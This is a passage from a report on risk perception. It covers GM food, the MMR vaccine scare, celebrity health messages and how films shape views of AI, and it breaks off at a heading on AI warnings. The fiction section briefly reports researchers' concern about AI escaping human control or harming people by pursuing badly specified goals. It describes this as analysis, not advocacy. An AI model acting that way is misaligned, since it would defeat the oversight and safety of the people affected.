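Other researchers doubt that coverage is the main influence on how people judge a risk, and many think trust is. In the causal chain account, people who trust regulators conclude that the risk is small and therefore accept the product. In the associationist account, people start with a general liking or dislike of GM food, which influences what they say about both the risk and the regulators.

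*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) compared the two accounts using three datasets on the British public. The results favoured the associationist account, in which trust is more a consequence of accepting GM food than a cause. If that account is right, a government should not expect to gain much support for GM crops by making its regulators more trusted.

The associationist account explains why people who dislike a technology also tend to distrust those who oversee it, but it explains the events of 1999 less well. If a single general attitude determined all the answers, perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust should have changed together. In the study by Frewer and colleagues, each followed a different pattern.

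Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) suggest in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that another reason Europeans rejected GM food was that they saw no point in it. In group discussions in ten countries, participants asked why anyone should modify food when the shops were full and the food was already good. The same people were generally positive about medical uses of biotechnology, which they expected to relieve pain and cure illness.

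The researchers then turned to a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They sorted respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed a risk to future generations, and checked how many in each group wanted to encourage its development:

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and no risk | 14% | 81% |
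| Benefits and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefits and no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefits and risk | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw benefits, support for GM food was 29 points lower if they also saw a risk. Among those who saw no benefits, the gap was only 10 points, because few of them supported GM food anyway. A regression that controlled for trust, knowledge of biology, gender, education and general optimism about technology showed the same pattern. The table covers only the 4,524 people who took a side on both questions, so the 62 percent is not a share of all Europeans.

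Gaskell and colleagues use this result to explain the difference between the continents. In the same survey, 69 percent of Americans agreed that GM food was useful, against 46 percent of Europeans. They allow that alarming coverage may have caused people to see no benefits, but point out that newspapers often reported that mobile phones might damage the brain, and that people kept buying the phones because they were useful.

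The comparison is only partly convincing. A phone's usefulness is obvious to anyone who owns one, whereas the main benefits of the early GM crops went to farmers, so shoppers had little experience to weigh against the headlines. Frewer and colleagues found that the perceived benefit of GM food fell in Britain during the coverage, so amplification may have partly caused the belief that it was pointless.

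Each explanation accounts for a different part of the public reaction. Media coverage best explains the timing, including why perceived risk climbed in spring 1999 and then dropped. Trust and prior attitudes help explain why a story about potatoes that were never sold alarmed a country that had recently been through BSE. The lack of benefits explains why support did not return when the coverage stopped, and why the alarm did not spread to GM medicines.

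### The law in 2026 and the cost of delay

The EU still applies strict rules to the GM crops of the 1990s, but it has loosened them for some newer techniques. These techniques edit a plant's own DNA or add genes only from plants it could cross with naturally. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament adopted a regulation that divides the resulting plants into two categories, as Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law will treat them like ordinary plants. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants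 to boost innovation*.

The regulation took effect on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 2028. Most of the objections concern choice. Austria's producers of GM-free food complain in ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that shoppers will have no labels or traceability for category 1 products. Shoppers raised the same complaint about unlabelled soya thirty years ago. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders have each sued to overturn the law. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, notes in a later review that the industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

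Supporters of the technology say that the alarm led to deaths, and their main example is Golden Rice. Its inventors announced it in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over about a decade.

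That estimate assumes that the rice was ready and that opposition kept it from farmers. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and development, disputed this in 2016, attributing the delay largely to breeding problems, since Golden Rice had yielded less than existing varieties in Philippine field trials. Greenpeace argues that supplements and a more varied diet are better remedies for vitamin A deficiency. In the wider dispute over GM crops, *Agricultural GMOs and their associated pesticides* (Antoniou, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) rejects the charge that critics spread misinformation.

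Breeding problems caused part of Golden Rice's delay, so it is unreasonable to blame European newspapers or campaigners for all of it. Those problems do not explain the later reversal in the Philippines, which approved the crop for commercial growing in 2021. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace went to court.

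## Vaccines: a false claim, news coverage and celebrities

Unlike the British shoppers who avoided GM food in 1999, parents who refuse a vaccine create a health risk, because their child can catch the disease and, if enough parents refuse, it spreads to other families. Britain had a vaccine scare around the same time, over the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Researchers recorded what journalists reported, what the public believed and how many children were vaccinated, so a false claim about the vaccine can be traced from one medical paper to outbreaks of measles.

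### One paper and the fall in vaccination

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and twelve co-authors published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* about 12 children with an unusual bowel disease. They suggested that the MMR vaccine might be linked to the disease and to autism. With only 12 cases and no comparison group, they could not establish either link. Children have their first dose soon after their first birthday, shortly before many parents notice signs of autism, so some diagnoses will follow the injection by chance. Speers and Lewis (2004) add in *Journalists and jabs* that the evidence in the paper concerned the measles virus, not the vaccine.

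At a press conference, Wakefield went further and proposed that children have three separate vaccines, a year apart. The idea gave worried parents something specific to ask for, even though none of his co-authors endorsed it, nobody had tested it, and it would have left children unprotected for longer.

Ten of Wakefield's co-authors retracted the paper's interpretation in 2004, and the Lancet retracted the whole paper in 2010. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of vaccine refusal, the regulator of British doctors found that Wakefield had hand-picked the children and that lawyers for parents suing vaccine manufacturers had funded some of his research. The regulator then struck him off the medical register. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, calls the study fraudulent and cites Danish research on 657,461 children that found no link between MMR and autism, even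 in children at high risk of autism.

Most of the damage was years old by the time of the retraction. The table shows the share of British two-year-olds who had received a first dose. The figures up to early 2003 come from Speers and Lewis and from a companion paper, *Misleading media reporting?* (2003), by Lewis and Speers. The later figures come from *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* (2021), by Torracinta, Tanner and Vanderslott.

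| Period | Two-year-olds with a first dose |
|---|---|
| Peak before the decline | 92% |
| Around February 2002 | 84% |
| Early 2003 | below 80% |
| 2003–04, whole year | about 81% |
| 2011 | 90% |

These figures slightly overstate the loss of protection, because the official count left out children who had the separate vaccines. Uptake was also much lower than the national average in some places, falling to 68 percent in Swansea, South Wales, in 2003.

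The outbreak there came a decade later, in 2012 and 2013, when doctors in South Wales reported more than 1,000 cases of measles (Walsh, Thomas and colleagues, 2014, *The impact of the media on the decision of parents*). It was the largest British outbreak since the MMR programme began. Uptake among Welsh toddlers had recovered by then, but about 6,800 children and teenagers in Swansea, 16 percent of that age group, had not had both doses. Children aged 5 to 14 had the most cases. Many parents who had refused the vaccine despite years of official reassurance changed their minds once measles reached their own town, and by August 2013 health workers had given an estimated 78,000 catch-up doses.

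Measles has since returned on a larger scale. England confirmed 2,911 cases in 2024, the most since 2012, and the United States had more than 2,000 in 2025, the most since 1992. In January 2026 the World Health Organization announced that Britain no longer counted as having eliminated the disease. Health authorities aim for 95 percent of children to have two doses, but only about 89 percent of English two-year-olds had even a first dose in 2024–25. Wakefield's paper alone does not explain these cases well. Many patients were small children whose parents decided about vaccination two decades after it appeared, and families also miss vaccinations because they cannot easily get an appointment.

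### False balance

False balance means giving a fringe claim as much coverage as a scientific consensus, so that the audience thinks the question is still open. Journalists do this out of a habit from political reporting, where presenting both sides is usually fair.

British coverage of MMR peaked in 2002, four years after Wakefield's paper. On February 3 the BBC programme Panorama took up his case, and reports of a measles outbreak in London followed. Lewis and Speers analysed 561 press, television and radio reports from late January to mid-September, more than half of which appeared in the first month. The possible link with autism featured in 69 percent, and evidence that the vaccine was safe in only 37 percent. Reports often put both in one sentence, writing that ministers "insisted" the vaccine was safe although "some doctors" had linked it to autism. Readers could not tell from such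 sentences that nearly all the research supported the vaccine's safety.

The coverage therefore favoured the claim and did not even give the two sides equal weight. Speers and Lewis found two reasons for this. Science and medical correspondents wrote only 20 percent of the stories, so most were written by reporters with little practice in weighing studies. And because almost every medical expert supported the vaccine, reporters turned to parents for the opposing view. Of the parents they quoted, 67 percent opposed MMR and 13 percent supported it, although about 84 percent of children were getting it at the time. Officials then had to respond with statistics to mothers' accounts of their autistic children.

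Tony Blair, the prime minister, made matters worse by refusing to say whether his baby son Leo had had the injection, telling reporters that this was a private matter. Two thirds of the public knew of his answer that April, and slightly more knew of it in October. Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, in *The media and public understanding of the MMR controversy*, think that if Leo had been vaccinated, the refusal was a mistake for public health, because it let people suppose that Blair had seen the evidence and decided against MMR. A parent in Swansea concluded just that in the survey by Walsh and colleagues. Blair had some reason for caution, though, because the Mirror had mocked him three years earlier for saying that he ate GM food.

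The Cardiff researchers also surveyed about 1,000 people in April 2002 and another 1,000 in October. Two thirds could name autism as the condition in question. The share who said the evidence was equal on both sides rose from 39 percent in April to 53 percent in October, while the share who thought most research supported Wakefield fell from 25 to 20 percent. In October, only 23 percent knew that the evidence favoured the vaccine.

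The mistaken belief in a scientific stalemate spread after most of the coverage had ended. This differs from the GM case, in which Frewer and colleagues found that perceived risk fell along with the number of stories. Lewis and Speers attribute the spread to people forgetting the details of a controversy but remembering that two sides disagreed. Beliefs about the evidence also correlated with vaccine choice. Among people who would choose MMR for a child, 41 percent knew that the evidence pointed to no link, compared with 20 percent of those who preferred separate vaccines. The survey cannot show which came first, because people who already distrusted MMR may have judged the evidence to fit that view.

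In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims for it, one presented only the claims against it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that the article made readers less certain by leading them to believe that experts were divided. In a second experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), the same researchers gave 320 undergraduates a similar set of articles, and those who read the balanced one were also less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children.

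These experiments are good evidence that false balance misleads people about what scientists think, and the survey results suggest that this happened nationally. The experiments are weaker evidence about vaccination itself, because participants read only one article and undergraduates' plans for children they do not have may be a poor guide to whether parents vaccinate.

### From coverage to refusal

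Mason and Donnelly (2000), in *Impact of a local newspaper campaign*, found something close to a natural experiment in Wales. The South Wales Evening Post, which sells in and around Swansea, began attacking the MMR vaccine in July 1997. In the first three months it printed five front-page lead stories and at least 21 other pieces on the subject. Mason and Donnelly compared children who turned two in the summer of 1998 with those who had done so a year earlier:

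| Area | Uptake before | Uptake after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Evening Post sells | 91.0% | 77.4% | −13.6 |
| Rest of Wales | 89.2% | 86.8% | −2.4 |

Both areas received the national news, so the extra fall of about 11 points is a fair estimate of the effect of whatever was different about Swansea. Mason and Donnelly consider the newspaper the most likely cause but accept that a study of this type cannot prove it. Anxious local parents could have prompted both the campaign and the refusals. The campaign started seven months before Wakefield's Lancet paper, so the paper did not start the scare in Swansea, though it must have strengthened it.

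In 2002 Walsh and colleagues sent questionnaires to individual parents in the same area, some whose children had received every routine vaccine except MMR and some whose children had received them all. Refusers were slightly more likely to read the Evening Post (74 percent against 65, a gap that chance could explain). But 82 percent of the refusers who read it said it had influenced them, compared with 64 percent of readers in the other group. Refusers were also much more likely to cite the internet and vaccine pressure groups, and less likely to cite their health visitor, the nurse who calls on families with young children. Only 66 refusers replied, and people who have made a contested decision may look for articles that justify it.

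The United States had no such fall in uptake, and pollsters had rarely asked Americans about MMR before 1998. In *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, Motta and Stecula (2021) therefore used the 74,850 reports of suspected MMR side effects submitted to a federal database between 1990 and 2019 as a proxy for skepticism. Comparing the trends before and after Wakefield's paper was published, they estimated an immediate jump of about 70 reports a month. Reports about the childhood Hib vaccine showed no such jump, so a general change in reporting habits is an unlikely cause. News stories about MMR also became more negative in the weeks after publication.

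The jump is good evidence that the paper changed how Americans reacted to the vaccine, but it does not measure opinion, because doctors file many of the reports and may have become more watchful themselves. The jump, roughly 850 reports a year, is also less than half of the rise in the annual total, which went from under 2,000 to over 4,000 by 2004. The rest of the rise came later and may have had other causes. An earlier American study had found only a small and brief effect on refusals. American parents apparently became more suspicious of the vaccine but mostly kept using it.

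### Jenny McCarthy and trust in celebrities

The claim's most famous advocate was Jenny McCarthy, an American actress and television host. In September 2007 she told Oprah Winfrey's audience that her son had developed autism after his MMR injection. She became the public face of Generation Rescue, a charity that blamed vaccines for autism, and in June 2008 she led a march in Washington under the slogan "Green Our Vaccines". She said she was not against vaccination, and asked for fewer ingredients in vaccines and a slower schedule.

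Doctors feared her influence, but nobody has measured it well. In January 2009 Gary Freed and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked a national sample of American parents whom they trusted on vaccine safety. *Surveys* (2011), from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports that 76 percent trusted their child's doctor a lot and 23 percent trusted government experts a lot. Only 2 percent trusted celebrities a lot, but another 24 percent trusted them somewhat.

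McCarthy may still have influenced parents. Of the same parents, 65 percent placed some trust in parents who believed that a vaccine had harmed their child, and McCarthy spoke as one of them. A celebrity can also raise a worry in people who do not trust her. In a separate survey of 696 American doctors in early 2009, 89 percent received at least one request a month to spread out a child's vaccines, as McCarthy was urging. The paediatrician Robert Sears had also offered parents an alternative schedule in a popular 2007 book, and the survey does not show how much either of them contributed to the requests.

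### Angelina Jolie and the action people can take

The best-measured case of celebrity influence on health involved an accurate message. On May 14, 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she had undergone a preventive double mastectomy because a faulty BRCA1 gene put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. She urged women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer to seek information and medical experts.

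Evans, Barwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Angelina Jolie effect*, collected records from 21 British clinics that see women with a family history of breast cancer. Referrals in June and July, after Jolie's article, rose from 1,981 in 2012 to 4,847 in 2013, and they stayed at about twice the 2012 level until October. The increase did not come simply from women who had no reason to attend, since 66.5 percent of those referred in Manchester met the criteria for an appointment, against 63 percent the year before. Part of the rise had another cause. Britain's health guidance body was issuing new advice on familial breast cancer that year, and referrals were already up 17 percent before the article. But they climbed steeply in May, before the final guidance came out, and referrals for other cancers did not rise.

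The American evidence is less favourable. *Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (Desai and Jena, 2016) found that daily BRCA tests rose by 64 percent in the three weeks after Jolie's article. Yet the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10 to 7 percent (medwireNews, 2016), which suggests that many of the additional women did not carry the mutation. *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US* (Liede, Cai and colleagues, 2018) followed the same insurance records for longer and excluded women who already had cancer. It found a lasting rise in preventive mastectomies among women with no record of a BRCA test, but no change in the trend among tested women. Some women may have copied Jolie's operation without the test result that had justified it for her. The finding is fragile, since part of it disappears when women with very early breast tumours are excluded. The lead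 author also worked for the drug company Amgen.

In an American survey that Evans and colleagues cite, three quarters of respondents knew about Jolie's operation, but fewer than one in ten had the information needed to compare her risk with that of a woman without the mutation.

More than 400,000 extra women in England went for cervical screening around the time the reality television star Jade Goody was diagnosed with cervical cancer and died of it. Among those aged 25 to 49, women who were years overdue far outnumbered those who attended early. After the American presenter Katie Couric campaigned for bowel cancer screening on her programme in 2000, doctors performed more colonoscopies for nine months.

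In each of these cases people had a clear action to take, either asking for a referral or booking a test. Wakefield and the newspapers also offered one, which was to choose separate vaccines, and about 30 percent of the British public said in the Cardiff surveys that they would. This suggests that famous people change attention and behaviour most when they give people something definite to do, and that they can do so whether the message is true or false. Celebrity statements about AI seldom give people something definite to do.

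The evidence for the first half of that claim is decent but selective. Researchers can count referrals and screenings, so they study the celebrities who prompted them. When a star's vague warning changed nothing, there are no clinic records to compare. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The false message with the best evidence of an effect came from a doctor and a local newspaper. For McCarthy, the obvious celebrity example, there is no equivalent of the Welsh uptake figures or the British referral records.

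## What fiction teaches audiences about AI

Researchers could trace Angelina Jolie's influence through clinic records, but films and series about AI leave no comparable record of their effects on audiences, so researchers have relied on surveys and short experiments. These studies show that many people picture AI as a robot, much as films do. They give weaker support to the common claim that fiction has made people afraid of AI.

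### What the stories contain

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four pairs. The first is immortality and inhumanity, where people hope AI will let them live far longer but fear becoming less human in the process. The second is ease and obsolescence, where they hope for a life without work but fear that nobody will need them. The third is gratification and alienation, where they hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then lose interest in one another. The fourth is dominance and uprising, where they hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them. Whether people feel the hope or the fear depends on who seems to be in control.

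The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which reports on four workshops with more than 150 experts, also treats control as a central theme. In one analysis presented there, of more than 100,000 film subtitles, loss of control was a recurring motif in the films about AI. The theme is older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a man's creation turns on him, and in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", the robots destroy their makers.

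Practical pressures help explain why popular AI stories in English resemble one another. Film-makers need characters whom actors can play, so most AI on screen has a human body, often an exaggerated one like the muscular T-800 in *The Terminator*. Writers need conflict, and a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. These pressures do not make menacing machines inevitable. The Royal Society notes that the Japanese most often represent intelligent machines with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

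Menacing machines may not be the majority even in English-language fiction. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) point out that scholars who thought they were had discussed examples without counting them systematically. Audience opinion is a rough substitute for such a count. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about fifteen films, series and video games. For fourteen of them, the most common answer was that the portrayal of AI mixed positive and negative. More people called the portrayal negative than positive for only three: the *Terminator* franchise, *The Matrix* and *Westworld*. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 murders astronauts, yet 21 percent called the portrayal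 positive and 19 percent called it negative. Audiences evidently do not always take the lesson that a critic would expect from the plot.

Scholars of AI see popular stories about it as extreme. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars complained that storytellers present AI as a cure for the world's problems, a kind of magic, a superintelligence that takes over, or a threat to people's livelihoods. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as housework, gardening, care for the elderly and nature conservation. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies, which all gain attention from extremes. These are the impressions of people who work on AI every day and may notice a story's mistakes more quickly than other viewers.

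### Plots and real risks

The best-known AI films often feature a human-like body, malice, a sudden revolt and a single hero. Some of these elements depart further than others from the risks that researchers describe.

Fiction probably misleads audiences most by giving AI a body. Much of the harm AI already does comes from unseen software, such as programs that make biased decisions about people or invade their privacy. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) worry that people who imagine AI with a body will think of gun-carrying robots and overlook biased algorithms. Armed robots are not pure fantasy, though, since governments have spent years discussing limits on weapons that choose their own targets.

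In *The Terminator*, a defence system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity out of malice. Researchers who fear a catastrophe instead usually describe a capable system that harms people while pursuing a goal its developers specified badly. One participant in a focus group run by Nader and colleagues understood this, and expected an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

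Some researchers think AI could escape human control quickly, while others expect people to hand over decisions gradually until they can no longer take them back. Gradual dependence is hard to film, but E. M. Forster depicted it in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people worship the machine that runs their world until it breaks down.

Films in which a hero destroys the machine depict the loss of control that worries researchers, but they mislead audiences about how it might happen and what anyone could do to prevent it. Proposals for reducing AI risk involve testing, monitoring, laws and international agreements, which depend on many people doing unexciting work rather than on a hero.

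### How a story could change beliefs

Researchers have proposed several ways that stories could shape beliefs. One is cultivation, in which people who see the same kind of portrayal for years gradually come to think that the world is like that. George Gerbner developed the idea to explain the effects of television, and later researchers applied it to single genres such as science fiction. If cultivation affects views of AI, heavy viewers of science fiction should come to see AI differently from light viewers.

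Narrative transportation is absorption in a plot. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to form beliefs that fitted it. One explanation is that absorbed readers argue with the story less. A single gripping film could therefore change someone's mind.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. Someone who thinks of the Terminator as soon as a pollster mentions AI may therefore overestimate the chance of a robot uprising. If films have this effect, reminding people of them just before asking for their opinion should change their answers.

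People's views of AI can also influence which stories they choose, because those who already fear AI or are enthusiastic about it may choose stories that suit them. A single survey can show that viewers of science fiction hold certain views, but not that the viewing caused them.

### What audiences say

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online, 85 percent of whom had heard of AI. For each of the eight hopes and fears, they wrote one statement and asked people whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true.

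| Idea about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Replaces the need for humans (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthens military power (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Makes computers more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Becomes the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Makes us prefer AI company to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 18% |
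| Lets us live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Makes us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four best-known ideas were also the four that people thought most likely, as the availability explanation predicts. However, the lesser-known ideas were also more extreme, which may be why people doubted them. Concern also does not depend on having heard a story, since alienation worried as many people as obsolescence did, although far fewer had heard of it. The uprising statement did not mention malice or revolt, so the 30 percent who thought it likely may not have been expecting anything like *The Terminator*.

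About 62 percent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. The researchers found no relation between this powerlessness and the ideas people had heard, which suggests that it doesn't come from watching heroes solve the problem. Respondents blamed their age, their lack of expertise, the power of business and government, or the impossibility of stopping technology.

Fiction's influence is easier to detect in how people picture AI. Of the 622 Britons who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans what first came to mind, and 29 percent said robots. When Nader and colleagues asked respondents for one word, 37 percent named a robot or android.

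Fewer people named particular films. Only 14 of the Britons mentioned fiction. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, 11 percent of the Americans did, and *The Terminator* was the most common example. People may have learned the robot image from films without remembering which ones, but they also see real robots in the news. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021), a guide for campaigners, attributes public thinking on AI partly to science fiction about "robots taking over" and partly to deeper assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology.

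In the survey by Nader and colleagues, people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Those who considered screen portrayals realistic were slightly more likely to believe it, by 24 percent to 19. They were also more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to say that it could replace jobs. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 42 percent of those who thought the portrayals realistic could imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15 percent of those who thought them unrealistic. These figures do not show that the films changed anyone's view, because a viewer who already finds such a relationship plausible will probably see *Her*, a film about a man who loves his computer's operating system, as realistic.

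Respondents rated the anthology series *Black Mirror* the most realistic of the fifteen titles, at 57 percent, compared with 35 percent for the *Terminator* franchise. Many episodes show people harming one another with plausible gadgets, so the rating may reflect respondents' view of human nature as much as their view of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Petruzzelli and colleagues as evidence that the series influences public discussion of technology, though such discussion may not change people's minds.

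### Separating cause from choice

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later to test whether watching science fiction preceded a change in attitude. Those who had watched more of it at the start did not become more or less supportive of AI than the others did, which is evidence against simple cultivation.

The effect of science fiction seemed to depend on how closely people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. Among those who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who rarely watched the genre. Among fans, it was 2.65 for those who rarely talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. The researchers suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive, led fans to discount the menacing machines in science fiction, while people focused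 on them in conversation. These interactions explained less than one percent of the variation in attitudes, and the researchers did not assign participants what to watch.

An experiment in the March survey did use random assignment. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave everyone a definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. Some saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots, or a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film.

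The film pictures had no effect by themselves. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the optimistic sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning, but neither differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, when the optimistic sentence appeared with voice assistants. The images apparently mattered only when a sentence gave people a way to interpret them. This is a fair test of availability, because the pictures reminded people of films they already knew, but it does not test the effect of being absorbed in a plot, which a glance at a picture cannot produce.

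In a 2018 experiment, summarised on the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films affect opinions about autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of exploiting Hollywood to frighten people. Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen. They asked half the sample this before the questions about autonomous weapons and the other half afterwards, and they varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

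Neither the campaigners' slogan nor the reminder of films changed opinion overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more, especially if they were asked about films first. Because the researchers randomised the order of the questions, the reminder probably strengthened the fans' opposition. The general difference between fans and others could still reflect who chooses to watch such films. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill, so the slogan probably does not explain why so many Americans oppose these weapons.

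Fiction can also calm people. Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran a field experiment, published in 2015, in which people met a human-like robot called Telenoid. Those who had first read a short science fiction story about it found it less eerie than those who had read an information leaflet or nothing. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the story is the likely cause. It may have helped readers make sense of a strange object.

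Documentaries might have stronger effects because audiences expect them to be true. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change, and *Blackfish* (2013), about captive killer whales, to argue that films can make the public care more about an issue. Neither film is about AI, and viewers who disliked what they saw in *Blackfish* could respond simply by not visiting marine parks.

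All these surveys and experiments on AI and robots predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. People who now use a chatbot every day can compare HAL with their own experience and may rely less on films. Fluent chatbots may also make the old films seem more realistic. Results from 2020 cannot show which effect is stronger.

### When a warning sounds like a film

A film can also attenuate the perception of a risk if it gives people a reason to dismiss a real warning. In 2014, when *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent AI, was in cinemas, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the Independent that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so could be a very serious mistake. An article in City AM, a London business newspaper, is headlined "Malevolent superintelligence? That's science fiction, not reality".

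News editors may unintentionally encourage readers to dismiss AI risk. The Royal Society reports that many British news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the picture adds a symbol to the risk signal, which could make the danger seem vivid or silly. Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to seem silly. They argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes leave audiences thinking that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains and does not merit serious policy debate. They cite works about popular culture but do not measure the effect.

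The available measurements only partly support them. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 49 percent of respondents called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI unrealistic, so many readers could well discount a warning that reminded them of the films. Brewer and colleagues' guess about fans who follow the news is consistent with this, since those fans may have learned to see menacing machines as exaggerations.

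The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues suggests that film villains don't make warnings about AI seem ridiculous. People who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the sentence about the end of humanity supported AI less than people who read the sentence alone. If the villains had made the warning seem ridiculous, they should have supported it more. But the researchers asked about support for developing, funding or banning AI, not whether people took the idea of extinction seriously. A direct test would give people the same expert warning with and without a reference to a film and ask how credible they found it.

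### Stories that widen the list of harms

Stories can also help people think about dangers that Hollywood ignores. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 45 participants in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, using a language model to write very short stories about ordinary people using health products such as a stress monitor, some with good outcomes and some with bad ones. In earlier exercises, such as the Black Mirror Writers Room, people also used speculative fiction to think about new technology.

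Participants described the possible benefits and harms of a health AI system. One group did so without preparation, another read stories first, and a third read stories and discussed them with experts simulated by an AI. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. In the group without stories, 79 percent of the harms fell into three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and violation of privacy. The other groups named a wider range, and only participants who had discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms or harms to political life.

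Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers are distributed more evenly. A perfectly even spread over 17 types would score about 4.1. The group without stories scored 2.3, the readers 2.9 and those who also held discussions 3.7. The range of benefits also widened across the three groups, from 2.4 to 3.2 to 3.9, so the stories did not simply make people gloomier.

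Random assignment would make the stories a likely cause of the difference between the readers and the unprepared group, but the study is small and its participants were mostly university people with technical backgrounds. Some may simply have repeated harms they had just read about. The two coders who classified the answers agreed only moderately. The largest gain was in the group that had discussions, which cinema audiences do not have unless they talk about the film afterwards.

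## Warnings about AI from celebrities, scientists and company leaders

Audiences know that HAL and Skynet are fictional, but a physicist or company head who warns that AI could end humanity is making a claim about the real world that few listeners can check. Their response therefore depends largely on whether they trust the speaker. Prominent people have given such warnings since 2014, and for most of that time they had no accident to cite as evidence.

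### The warnings from 2014 to 2026

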